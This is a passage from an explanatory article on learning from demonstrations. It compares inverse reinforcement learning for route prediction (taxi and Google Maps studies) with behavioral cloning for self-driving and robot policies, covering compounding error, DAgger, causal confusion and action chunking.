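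The formula also compares whole routes, which affects the probabilities it assigns. Suppose three routes are equally good, but two of them share their first road. A model that applies Boltzmann rationality separately at each turn assigns a probability of 50% to the route with its own first road and 25% to each of the others. The maximum-entropy model assigns each route a probability of one third.

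### What a toll is worth

Suppose a toll route takes 10 minutes, a free route takes 12, and 70% of drivers take the free one. Suppose also that each minute costs 0.2, in the units of the formula. The free route then costs 2.4, and the toll route costs 2 plus the unknown cost $t$ of paying the toll. Under the exponential formula, the difference in cost equals the logarithm of the odds:

$$(2 + t) - 2.4 = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

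This gives $t \approx 1.25$, so drivers dislike the toll as much as about 6.2 extra minutes. If training started with $t$ at zero, the model would predict that 60% of drivers pay the toll, and training would raise $t$ until the prediction fell to the observed 30%.

Now suppose roadworks slow the free route to 18 minutes. Its penalty in the model rises to 3.6, compared with 3.25 for the toll route, and the model predicts that 41% of drivers will take the free route. A program that copied only the original choice rate would still predict 70%.

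The 70% split gives one equation with two unknowns, so the cost of a minute had to come from other choices. If a minute cost 0.1, the toll would be worth 10.5 minutes and the model would predict that 56% stay on the slow free route. If a minute cost 0.4, the toll would be worth 4.1 minutes and only 17% would stay. All three versions fit the original split exactly. Watching drivers choose between two free routes that differ only in time could show which is right. If 73% of them took the faster route when it saved five minutes, a minute would cost 0.2.

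Behavioral cloning could learn this too, if its inputs included travel times and the recordings covered days when those times varied. With only two routes, the exponential formula is the same as logistic regression, an ordinary supervised learning method. Inferring costs has a bigger advantage when a trip consists of many choices, because the same cost per minute applies on every road.

Economists had independently developed the same mathematics to study people's decisions over time. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the two models predict identical behavior when their units match. Economists attribute the randomness in people's choices to influences the researcher can't see, while engineers attribute it to a preference for varied choices, and records of the choices can't show which explanation is right.

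Economists have also examined when such estimates predict the effect of a new toll. In *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, a review of this research, Tran, Bui and Mai (2026) warn that a reward that reproduces current routes may fail to predict how drivers respond to a toll or a closed road. The drivers who pay the toll today may be running late, in which case the estimate mixes their hurry with everyone's dislike of tolls. Also, if the share of drivers on the free route fell from 70% to 41%, that route would probably speed up and some drivers would return. Tran and colleagues found little evidence from real interventions of this kind.

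### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

In *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, Ziebart and colleagues used GPS data from 25 taxi drivers, who together drove more than 100,000 miles in about three months. The road network around the city had over 300,000 segments. The researchers compared a model that inferred drivers' route preferences with programs that copied past turns. The copying programs looked up what drivers had done at the same intersection, using only trips that had arrived by the same roads or were heading for the same area.

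| Method | Next turn correct | Predicted route shares at least 90% of the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Best copying program | 86.2% | 30.1% |
| Fastest route | not tested | 44.0% |
| Inferred costs | 93.2% | 61.0% |

The program using inferred costs also took into account the time of day and traffic reports. Without these, it still got 91.0% of turns right. A modest advantage at each turn can become a large one over a whole route. If a trip had ten such intersections and the errors were independent, a program with 86.2% accuracy per turn would get the whole trip right 23% of the time, compared with 49% for one with 93.2% accuracy.

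The copying programs had too few examples to make use of precise destinations. When they treated the whole map as a single destination, they predicted 85.8% of turns. When they divided it into four million cells, which located each driver's destination almost exactly, accuracy fell to 59.3%, not far above the 46.4% expected from random guessing. Hardly any past trip had passed the same intersection on the way to the same cell. The inferred costs avoid this problem because every trip in the data helps to estimate the cost of a mile of interstate.

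The copying programs in this comparison were crude, however. A modern neural network could learn that two intersections are alike and apply what drivers did at one to the other, so goal inference would probably have a smaller advantage today.

The same model can also do inverse planning, which means estimating a driver's destination from the first part of a trip. After a fifth of the trip, its guess was 5.8 kilometers from the true destination on average, compared with 8.5 for the best copying program. An older system that simply assumed drivers head efficiently towards their destinations was off by 7.3 kilometers. By the time drivers had covered 90% of the route, the older system was nearly as accurate as the new one. Much of the benefit therefore came from assuming that drivers take efficient routes.

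### Planning inside the training loop

Each time training changes the weights, the program has to solve the planning problem again to predict which routes drivers will take.

The number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length, so Ziebart and colleagues used an algorithm that avoids listing them all. It works backward from the destination and gives each road segment a number $Z$, the sum of $e^{-\text{cost}}$ over all routes from there to the destination. The probability of each turn is its share of this sum. The algorithm then works forward from the starting point to calculate the expected number of times a driver uses each road. Trips to different destinations need separate calculations.

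This was manageable for one city. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) applied the method to the world's roads. Their network had 200 million states, each representing a road segment. They used 110 million recorded routes for training and 10 million for validation. They divided the world into regions and trained a separate reward model for each, in parallel. Merging every segment that had only one exit with the next segment and storing busy junctions more compactly together made training 2.7 times as fast.

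The new algorithm, Receding Horizon Inverse Planning, reduces the amount of planning. The older method that needs the least computation finds the single best route under the current weights and predicts that drivers will take it. Ordinary route-finding software can do this very quickly, but the method works poorly for real drivers, who make mistakes and have reasons the model leaves out. The maximum-entropy method works better because it gives every route some probability, but the calculation is slow.

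Receding Horizon Inverse Planning uses the slow calculation for the first $H$ steps from each point on the recorded route, then assumes that the driver takes the best route from there. It becomes the fast method when $H$ is zero and the maximum-entropy method when $H$ has no limit. An $H$ of 10 worked best, giving slightly more accurate routes than the maximum-entropy method and training 70% faster. Barnes and colleagues suggest that drivers may plan this way too, considering many options nearby and only approximating the rest of the trip. The final worldwide model still took the equivalent of 1.4 years of computing on a single graphics processor, with the work spread over many processors.

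Researchers are still looking for ways around the inner planning problem. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shares the time-consuming calculations among many related tasks. In three simulated environments, its running time less than doubled when the number of tasks rose from 8 to 128, while the running time of methods that handle each task separately grew roughly in proportion to the number of tasks. *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the loop with a single optimization, but only for systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and action.

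### How much the routes improved

Barnes and colleagues counted a suggested route as correct only if it matched the driver's route exactly. They compared their model with the fastest route and with a stronger baseline that added hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The model's share of correct routes was 15.9% higher than the stronger baseline's for cars and 24.1% higher for two-wheelers such as scooters. For cars worldwide, the share rose from about 43% to about 50% of trips. The two-wheeler figure comes from a smaller area because the data was not worldwide.

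The new algorithm accounts for little of this. With the same reward model, it beat the older inverse reinforcement learning methods by only 0.4% for cars and 0.2% for two-wheelers. The researchers used a looser threshold for statistical significance than usual, a p-value of 0.122. Their results for cars in nine metropolitan areas show that the form of the reward mattered much more.

| Method | Adjustable numbers in the worldwide reward model | Routes matched exactly |
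|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | none | 40.3% |
| Fastest route with hand-tuned penalties | none learned | 42.7% |
| Inferred reward, weighted sum of road features | 3,900 | 45.5% |
| Inferred reward, neural network | 144,000 | 46.3% |
| Inferred reward, separate value for every road segment | 360 million | 49.3% |
| Neural network and separate values combined | about 360 million | 50.3% |

Most of the improvement therefore came from giving each road segment its own value. This is still goal inference, because the program plans with those values and can find routes between places that no recorded trip connected. But a value specific to one street can't be applied to a newly built one, and in that respect it resembles a record of where drivers went.

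Such values also compensate for mistakes in the map. *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, 2023) describes a road in Nottingham that the map marked as private because it had a gate. Google Maps sent drivers on a long detour, although the gate was almost never closed and people regularly drove through. Training fixed the route by giving that segment a large positive reward, as if drivers enjoyed passing through the gate, when the actual error was in the map.

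The recorded trips are themselves biased because they came from people navigating with Google Maps. Tran and colleagues point out that the platform had selected those routes, so they may not show what drivers in general prefer. This probably helped the baseline in the comparison, since some drivers would have been following its suggestions. It also means that the inferred reward partly reflects how the old system chose routes. Each regional reward model also did worse outside its own region, which could reflect local tastes or just local map errors.

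Barnes and colleagues did not test behavioral cloning, so their results can't show how much worse copying would have done. They rejected it as impractical because the best turn at an intersection depends on the destination, whereas the reward for taking a road mostly doesn't. With 200 million road segments and, say, three exits from each, a table of rewards needs 600 million entries, but a table of turn probabilities for every destination needs 120 quadrillion.

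A neural network could compress that second table, but it would have to run at every step of every requested route. With an inferred reward, Google could calculate the value of every road in advance, store the results and use a fast search program to find the best route. Goal inference took a lot of computation to train but little to use, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

### Letting people's choices rank the routes

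A later system in a commercial navigation app relies more on copying. *SCASRec* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Alibaba's mapping business AMAP and its academic collaborators, describes a model that ranks candidate routes from a conventional planner. The model is trained by supervised learning on the routes people drove, and it also learns when to stop adding routes to the list. It does not estimate a reward for each road. Chen and colleagues chose supervised training partly to avoid the unstable results and unsafe experiments that reinforcement learning can involve.

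Every route the planner proposes reaches the destination, so the model only has to predict which one a person would choose. This is much easier than predicting every turn. It also limits the harm from copying in an unfamiliar place, since the driver still arrives even if the model ranks the routes badly.

Other researchers are trying to infer the preferences of individual drivers. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) criticizes most existing learning methods for not estimating how undesirable a particular driver finds each road. Drivers' preferences vary widely. When Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students to choose among seven routes between two familiar places, no route got more than eight votes in any of six situations, such as rush hour or after snow, so a single reward for everyone can't match all of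 their choices.

### Why roads suit goal inference

Road networks make the planning problem unusually easy. The map lists nearly every place a driver can be and every turn available there. A car that turns onto a street ends up on that street, so the program doesn't have to consider several possible results of each action. The cost of a route is the sum of the costs of its segments, which lets a search program find the best route without examining every one. This works even with 360 million adjustable numbers, because each segment's cost can still be calculated separately.

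A robot folding a towel has no comparable map of the positions the cloth can take, and the same pull can leave the cloth in a different position each time. Its designers would need an accurate simulator, or many trials on the real robot, to test what behavior a candidate goal would produce.

Writing text shares one advantage with driving, since adding a word to a sentence has a completely predictable result. But with 50,000 words to choose from at each step, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-word continuations. Whether a reply is good also depends on how its words fit together, so a program can't give each word a fixed score and search for the sentence with the best total. And a recorded conversation may not reveal what either person wanted from it, whereas a recorded drive ends at the driver's destination.

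## Self-driving by copying: errors that grow and cues that mislead

Choosing a route takes a few decisions per trip, but keeping a car on the road takes several every second. Each depends on what the driver can see, and no map lists every view of a road. For this part of driving, engineers have often used behavioral cloning, which needs only recordings of what a driver saw and did. Cloned policies have two well-known weaknesses. Small mistakes can carry the car into situations the demonstrator never faced, and the policy may rely on a cue that accompanied the right action but was not the reason for it.

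### A van that learned to steer

Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a small neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. The network received a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and readings from a laser range finder, and chose among 45 steering directions. Pomerleau trained it on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, each paired with the direction that would bring the van to the middle of the road seven meters ahead. The van then followed a 400-meter path through a wooded part of the campus at half a meter per second. A conventional program drove the same course twice as fast but had taken months to develop, while ALVINN's training took half an hour once the road-drawing software was ready.

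Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes a later version that copied a person instead. The network trained on live camera images while someone drove the van at about four miles per hour. The driver kept to the middle of the road, so the images never showed how to get back there. Software shifted and rotated each image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared to be up to 1.25 meters off course or turned by up to six degrees. With these extra images, the network learned to drive in about five minutes and could then drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour.

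Pomerleau calculated the steering directions for the altered images instead of recording them from the driver. He assumed that the driver was heading for a point a fixed distance ahead and would steer towards it from wherever the van was. The copying worked partly because he had added this assumption about the driver's goal.

### How mistakes add up

Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake with probability 0.001 at each step, as long as it is in situations like those in the recordings, and a drive lasts 100 steps. If each mistake spoiled only one step, the expected number of spoiled steps would be $100 \times 0.001 = 0.1$. Now suppose instead that the first mistake takes the car somewhere so unfamiliar that every later step goes wrong too.

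Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, set out the calculation for this case. If $\epsilon$ is the chance of a mistake per step and $T$ is the number of steps, the first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$. It then spoils that step and all the remaining ones, which makes $T-t+1$ steps. The expected cost is

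$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (T-t+1)\,\epsilon\,(1-\epsilon)^{t-1} \approx \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}$$

The approximation is accurate when a mistake is unlikely over the whole drive. Here it gives 5.05, close to the exact sum of 4.9, which is about 50 times the cost without feedback. The chance of a mistake is only 9.5%, but a mistake spoils about half the drive on average. On a drive of 200 steps, the expected cost rises to 18.8, nearly four times as much, because doubling the length roughly doubles both the chance of a mistake and the number of steps it can spoil.

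Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a general limit of this kind in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. If each step has a cost between 0 and 1, a cloned policy's expected total cost exceeds the demonstrator's by at most $T^2\epsilon$, which is 10 in this example. The limit is twice the sum above because the theorem also covers policies whose mistakes cluster at the start. A policy with a 10% chance of a mistake on the first step and none afterwards has the same average error rate of 0.001. If that mistake leads to a cost of 1 on each of the 100 steps, the expected total cost is $0.1 \times 100 = 10$.

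These are worst cases. A driver who drifts slightly towards the edge of the road can usually steer back within a few steps. If each mistake took five steps to correct, the total would be only 0.5 and would grow in proportion to the length of the drive. But a cloned policy can steer back only if it has learned how.

### Asking the demonstrator again

ALVINN's altered images showed the network situations that its own mistakes might lead to. A more general method is to let the learner make the mistakes and ask an expert what to do about them. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, call their version DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

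1. Train a policy on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and have the expert label each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken.
3. Add these examples to all the earlier ones, train a new policy on the whole collection, and go back to step 2.

Ross and colleagues prove that the extra cost is then at most about $uT\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is now the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, and $u$ is the most that one mistake can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert would need five steps to recover, the limit in the example is 0.5. If a mistake sends the car off a cliff, not even an expert can recover, so $u$ can be as large as the number of steps left, and the limit is no better than for cloning. Rajaraman and colleagues likewise found that asking an expert does not help in the worst case.

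Most mistakes in the experiments were recoverable. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a person demonstrated how to steer around a track floating in space, where a badly steered kart falls off. More demonstration laps did not reduce the cloned policy's falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover. The policy trained with DAgger, which added one lap of about 1,000 examples per round, almost never fell after five rounds and never fell after 15.

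In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance. The cloned policy often left Mario stuck against an obstacle, a position the expert had never been in. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the expert labeled those positions and later policies learned to get out of them.

The drawback is that the expert has to stay available. A program can label thousands of situations, but a human expert has to keep indicating how they would steer while the car does something else. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, consider this impractical in many settings. It can also be dangerous, because some of the most informative situations for the learner occur just before a crash.

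### The brake light on the dashboard

More demonstrations of the same kind did not help the kart, and more information about each situation can make driving worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two imaginary networks that learn to drive from camera images. One network's images include the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. In the recordings, the light predicts braking very well, so this network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car doesn't brake for a pedestrian. The other network's images leave out the dashboard, so that network has to learn to brake for the pedestrian, and it drives well.

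De Haan and colleagues call this causal misidentification, or causal confusion: a policy predicts the demonstrator's action from something that accompanies the action but doesn't cause it. They reproduced it in five simple tasks, including a simulated hopping robot and the video game Pong. In each task, they trained identical networks on the same demonstrations, but some networks also received the demonstrator's previous action. In the video games, the previous action appeared as a small number in the corner of the screen.

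Without the previous action, the policies' scores approached the demonstrator's as the number of demonstrations grew. With it, the policies needed many more demonstrations or failed completely. In Pong, the policy that could see the previous action played worse, even though it predicted the demonstrator's moves better on recordings it had not trained on. Choosing a policy by its accuracy on recorded data would therefore have meant choosing the worse player.

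The same thing happened in an experiment by Wang and colleagues, cited by de Haan and colleagues, in which networks learned to drive in the realistic video game GTA V. A network given the car's past positions predicted held-out demonstrations better than one without them. But when the networks drove, the one without past positions scored nearly twice as high on distance, needed fewer than half as many interventions, and had about half as many collisions, though the collision counts varied a lot.

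### Finding the cues that matter

De Haan and colleagues trained a single network to act on any subset of its inputs by hiding a random selection during training. They then tested different subsets to find out which inputs a policy should use. For Pong, they compressed each image into 30 numbers, which gives more than a billion possible subsets, so they tested a small sample and estimated from the results how much each number helped.

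They tested the subsets in two ways. In one, the network performed the task with different inputs hidden, and they compared the total scores. In the hill-climbing and hopping tasks, this recovered most of the lost performance within tens of attempts. It also worked in Pong, where the selected inputs captured the ball and paddles but not the number in the corner.

The other way was to ask an expert about the situations where the subsets led to the most disagreement. This took far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed tens of thousands to do as well on the hopping robot, but it didn't work in the Atari games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with an expert is an imperfect substitute for the score. But a score is evidence about the goal, which cloning doesn't normally provide, so the more successful method did more than copy.

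Other researchers have tried to manage without scores or further questions. *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a Pong policy that relied on the on-screen score and played badly when the researchers covered it. Their method groups the parts of an image that look like the same kind of object, then hides whole objects at random during training so that the policy can't depend on any one of them. Across 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on the screen, it raised the average score from 73% to 106% of a human player's. The median rose only from 44% to 51%, so a few games account for much of the increase in the average.

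Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, vary the starting conditions of the demonstrations instead. If some feature of the starting state affects both an observation and the expert's later actions, the observation may matter, so the method keeps it. Otherwise the method hides it. They prove that this never hides an observation the expert used, under assumptions that include the expert not having been fooled by misleading cues. They tested the method on two simple simulated tasks, balancing a pole and moving an arm to a target.

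### Repeating the last action

Many misleading cues reveal the demonstrator's previous action. A policy can learn to repeat that action, which Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call the copycat problem in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*. Suppose a recording shows a car waiting at a red light for 50 steps and then driving for 50. A policy that repeats the demonstrator's previous action gets every step right except the one where the light turns green. When that policy controls the car, the previous action is its own, so once it brakes, it never stops braking.

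The network can often work out the driver's previous action without receiving it directly, because two successive camera images show how the car has just moved. Pomerleau had guarded against a similar shortcut in the first ALVINN by replacing one of the network's inputs with random values early in training. That input was the network's previous output for whether the road was lighter or darker than its surroundings. The correct output rarely changed from one image to the next, so the network could have just copied the previous one.

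The copycat problem can cause a self-driving car to stay still after it has stopped. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) calls this the inertia problem and reports it in realistic driving tests. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) attributes it to low speed and a lack of acceleration going together in the training data.

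Wen and colleagues looked for copycats among policies that controlled six simulated robots using the two latest observations. They measured how well a separate network could predict each action from the previous nine. In all six tasks, the cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the demonstrator's. For the hopping robot, the prediction error was about an eighth as large. One walking robot fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some policies never got the half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, to start moving.

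Leaving out the earlier observation would remove the cue, but it would also remove useful information, such as how fast a joint is moving. Wen and colleagues therefore trained a second network to work out the previous action from the policy's internal signals, and trained the policy to make this difficult. The second network also received the current action, so the policy only had to discard information about the previous action that the current action didn't contain. The researchers also limited how much information the policy could pass on internally. The table shows average rewards for four of the robots.

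| Robot | Cloning, one observation | Cloning, two observations | Wen and colleagues' method | DAgger, 1,000 questions | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,120 | 1,780 |
| Walker | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,170 | 2,428 |
| Half-cheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,270 | 1,336 |
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,240 | 2,348 |

The new method got most of the way to DAgger's results on three of these robots without asking an expert any questions. On a simulated humanoid, every method failed badly, and even DAgger with 500,000 questions earned less than a fifth of the demonstrator's reward. These tests also used exact joint positions rather than camera images. Wen and colleagues say their improvements with images were not yet significant, which limits what the method offers a car that steers by camera.

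### Unfamiliar situations and wrong reasons

Compounding error and causal confusion both show up when the learner takes control, and tests on recorded data can miss both, but they have different causes. When Mario was stuck against an obstacle, the recordings contained no example of what to do there, so even a policy that relied on all the right cues could have failed. A car that stays put at a green light does so because its policy depends on the wrong cue, even though the recordings may include many examples of this ordinary situation.

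The two problems can also need different remedies. Training on off-center images teaches a car to return to the middle of the road, and covering the dashboard hides a misleading brake light, but neither remedy solves the other problem. DAgger can help with both, because the expert's labels cover unfamiliar positions and show that the car should brake for a pedestrian even when the light is off.

Spencer and colleagues see causal confusion, such as the misleading brake light, as another case of distribution shift rather than a separate problem: the learner's own actions change the inputs it receives. They argue that the learner in de Haan and colleagues' experiments could observe everything that influenced the demonstrator, so ordinary cloning would find the right policy if it had unlimited data covering every combination of inputs.

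Unlimited data would correct the mistake, but real recordings contain few of the examples needed to do so. In each stop, the brake light is off only at the step where braking should begin, and it is on for the rest. A policy can therefore get nearly all of the recorded steps right while missing the ones where braking should begin. Knowing that the brake light causes the mistake also gives an engineer something specific to fix.

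Even unlimited data would not help if the recordings left out the real cause of the demonstrator's action. Pfrommer and colleagues give the example of a driver who reacts to a car horn that the cameras don't pick up. Spencer and colleagues agree that in such cases a policy could perform badly no matter how many demonstrations it learned from.

### Practicing in a simulator

Four of the five researchers on Spencer's team worked at the self-driving company Aurora. One of them, Brian Ziebart, had earlier modeled the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers. The team wanted to reduce compounding error without needing an expert available to consult. They argue that how much help a learner needs depends on whether its model can reproduce the expert's policy and on which situations the expert visits.

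If the model can match the expert exactly, enough demonstrations are sufficient. Spencer and colleagues found that the standard test tasks of the time were this easy and that plain cloning did very well on them. Success on those tasks is therefore weak evidence that a method can cope with compounding error. If the model can't match the expert and will reach situations the expert never visits, an expert needs to label those situations.

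Between these extremes, the model is imperfect but the expert occasionally visits every situation the learner will reach. Engineers can then use a simulator instead of asking the expert more questions. They run the policy in it to see which situations the policy reaches, then retrain the policy with more weight on recorded examples from those situations. Suppose the policy in the earlier example reaches some situations up to ten times as often as the expert, and each mistake adds a penalty of at most one. The total penalty for plain cloning could then be as high as $100 \times 10 \times 0.001 = 1$, while the corrected method keeps it roughly in proportion to $T\epsilon$, which is 0.1.

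Rajaraman and colleagues also found that a learner that knows what each action leads to can limit the growth of its worst-case loss to $T^{1.5}$ instead of $T^2$. It can do this because it can work out how to stay near situations where it has seen the expert act.

With a simulator, a learner can also infer the driver's goal. If it knew the driver wanted to stay in the lane, it could plan its way back from the edge of the road, even if no recording showed anyone doing so. In the experiments on misleading cues, however, methods of this kind were not clearly better. De Haan and colleagues tested generative adversarial imitation learning, a relative of inverse reinforcement learning that practices until its behavior resembles the demonstrations. It did well on the hopping robot after about 1,500 practice runs but never beat chance in the Atari games. The method that hides objects at random also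 outperformed inverse reinforcement learning on six Atari games, without any practice.

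## Robot policies trained on large demonstration sets: why copying dominates

Behavioral cloning is the standard way to train large robot models, despite compounding errors and misleading cues. Most of these are vision-language-action models, which produce movements from camera images and a written instruction such as "put the carrot in the bowl".

Training usually starts with a network that has already learned from web data to answer questions about pictures. Engineers then train it further on robot demonstrations, most of which people record by steering a robot's arms remotely. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, traces the term in its title to RT-2, a 2023 model. RT-2's developers wrote each movement as a string of text tokens, so the model could learn to predict movements the same way it predicted words.

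Many newer models generate movements using diffusion or a closely related method, flow matching. During training, the network receives a recorded movement mixed with random noise and learns to remove the noise. In use, it starts from noise alone. These methods help when demonstrators do the same task differently. If half of them reach around a cup on the left and half on the right, a network that minimizes squared error learns the average path, which runs into the cup. A network that starts from noise can produce a path on either side.

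Demonstration sets have grown quickly. RT-2's predecessor learned from about 130,000 episodes in 2022. Two years later, the company Physical Intelligence trained its model π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data. More hours help, but variety seems to matter too. Physical Intelligence tested what each kind of data contributed to a later model, π0.5, and found that recordings from other robots and other places were important for working in unfamiliar homes. Web data mainly helped with objects missing from the robot recordings.

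### The practical case for cloning

A person can easily show a robot how to fold a towel, but writing a reward function that scores every crumpled state along the way is hard. Cloning doesn't need a reward function, a simulator or trial runs, so the robot doesn't have to move during training. Inverse reinforcement learning would infer a reward function from the demonstrations, but it would require the repeated planning that was slow even on road maps.

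Robot engineers also have less need to infer goals, because they can write them down. Each demonstration comes with an instruction that names the task, and a model can use the instruction to tell tasks apart unless it learns to ignore it. The instruction leaves out most of what the demonstrator was careful about, such as how hard to grip an egg, but the recorded movements include those details.

Cloning can also use almost any recording that pairs situations with actions. One public collection, Open X-Embodiment, combines over a million recordings of 22 types of robot from 21 institutions. Engineers can train one model on such a mixture by adding a label for the type of robot, without having to work out a shared reward function or simulate each type.

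Cloning also lets engineers use the usual tools of supervised learning, which already work for very large networks. Stanford's *RL for Robot Foundation Models*, a set of 2026 lecture slides, explains that engineers who find a bug after training on stored recordings can fix it and retrain on the same data, whereas with trial-and-error learning they also have to collect new data. Standard reinforcement learning can improve robot foundation models, but it takes an enormous number of attempts, and the results the slides cite for it come from simulation.

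### When the length of a task stops mattering

These conveniences would be worth little if cloned policies always failed on long tasks, as the quadratic bound on their errors might suggest. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the length of a task can largely drop out of the calculation. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the cloned policy $\hat{\pi}$ falls short of the expert's policy $\pi^*$ by at most

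$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat{\pi}) \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $J$ is the expected total reward, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training can choose from. The guarantee has several conditions:

- Training maximizes the log probability of the demonstrated actions. Engineers call this using the log-loss.
- The expert's own policy is among those the model can represent.
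- The expert always does the same thing in the same situation.
- The total reward for the whole task lies between 0 and $R$. If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, the length of the task has no effect. If each step can earn up to 1, then $R$ equals the number of steps, and the bound grows in proportion to it.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step. With separate parameters for each step, $\ln|\Pi|$ grows with the length of the task too.

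Suppose training chooses among a million policies, success earns a reward of 1, and the guarantee should hold with 95% probability. The bound for $n$ demonstrations is then about $140/n$, so with 1,400 demonstrations the policy's success rate is within 10 percentage points of the expert's, whether the task takes 50 steps or 5,000.

The proof works because comparing a bad policy with the recordings reveals its mistakes. If a policy would depart from the expert at some point on one trip in ten, about one demonstration in ten contains a disagreement, because the two visit the same situations until they first disagree. A few dozen demonstrations will probably rule that policy out, however long each trip is. In the earlier driving example, mistakes became more likely on longer drives. That need not happen under Foster and colleagues' conditions, because longer demonstrations also reveal more mistakes.

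If the expert varies its actions, the guarantee is weaker because the error may shrink only with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving the error could take four times as many. If each step also earns its own reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the task's length.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, using programs as experts. As the tasks got longer, the fraction of the total reward that the cloned policies lost relative to the expert stayed the same for the robot and shrank slightly in the game. They also proved that letting the learner ask the expert for corrections, as DAgger does, brings no general improvement when the policy uses the same parameters at every step. Corrections can still help when each step has separate parameters, and the proof doesn't cover models that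 can't represent the expert.

Human demonstrators don't fit these conditions well. They vary their movements, and a model given only the current image can't reproduce actions they base on memory.

### Small errors in continuous movements

The proof also depends on the policy choosing exactly the expert's action most of the time. A policy can do that when it chooses among the buttons of a video game or the words in a vocabulary. But a joint angle can take any value in a range, so a policy will nearly always be slightly off, and the outcome depends on whether those small errors grow.

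Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, proved that a copying policy's errors can grow exponentially, even on a machine where disturbances die away on their own. A made-up example shows how. Let $x$ be a gripper's distance in millimeters from the line it should follow, and let $u$ be its correction. On robot A, the distance after the next step is $0.5x + u$, and the expert uses $u = -x$. On robot B, it is $-0.5x + u$, and the expert uses $u = x$. Both experts halve the distance at every step.

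If the demonstrations never leave the line, $x$ is always zero, and recordings from the two robots look identical. A learner that uses B's rule on robot A turns a distance of $x$ into $0.5x + x = 1.5x$ at each step. An error of one millimeter becomes 3.3 meters in 20 steps.

In this example the learner could simply make no corrections. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed harder cases in which doing nothing would copy the demonstrations poorly. They showed that no smooth policy, meaning one whose action changes gradually with the situation, can both copy the expert well and remain stable on both possible machines. This result applies only to policies whose randomness, if any, is the same in every situation.

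The result applies to every method that learns only from the recordings, including inverse reinforcement learning. Even a learner that infers the right goal will move the gripper the wrong way if it doesn't know how the gripper responds. It may avoid the problem if it knows this or can experiment. On machines where disturbances grow by themselves, errors can explode with any kind of policy if the learner has only the expert's ordinary recordings.

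These are worst cases, and the walking robot that Foster and colleagues tested also had continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues also found an exception. Plain cloning works if the demonstrations are spread out enough around the usual path and the expert's actions keep the machine stable. The recordings then show what the expert does when slightly off course.

In a simulation of one of the difficult systems, plain cloning drifted far from the correct path. A diffusion policy did better, especially when it issued four or eight actions at a time. But random movements eventually stayed closer to the path than any of the learned policies.

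### Action chunking and stability

In what engineers call action chunking, the policy looks once, predicts perhaps 20 actions, and carries out some or all of them before looking again. Kadam and Parsa report that this is standard in recent models for robot arms. It's surprising that chunking helps, since a robot that looks less often is slower to react when something goes wrong.

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) attribute the benefit to the machine's stability. Suppose the learner on robot A still uses the wrong rule but plans four corrections at once. It expects the distance to halve each time, so it plans corrections of $x$, $0.5x$, $0.25x$ and $0.125x$. The actual distance goes to $1.5x$, $1.25x$, $0.875x$ and about $0.56x$. The error has shrunk by nearly half, whereas a learner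 that measured the distance again after every step would have made it about five times as large.

The chunk works because robot A reduces disturbances by itself when the learner stops reacting to them. A chunk of two would be too short because the error would still be $1.25x$ at the end. Zhang and colleagues proved that sufficiently long chunks keep the total error within a fixed multiple of the error on the demonstrations, however long the task is. The proof assumes that the machine is stable and that the planned actions would also be stable on the learner's implicit model of the machine.

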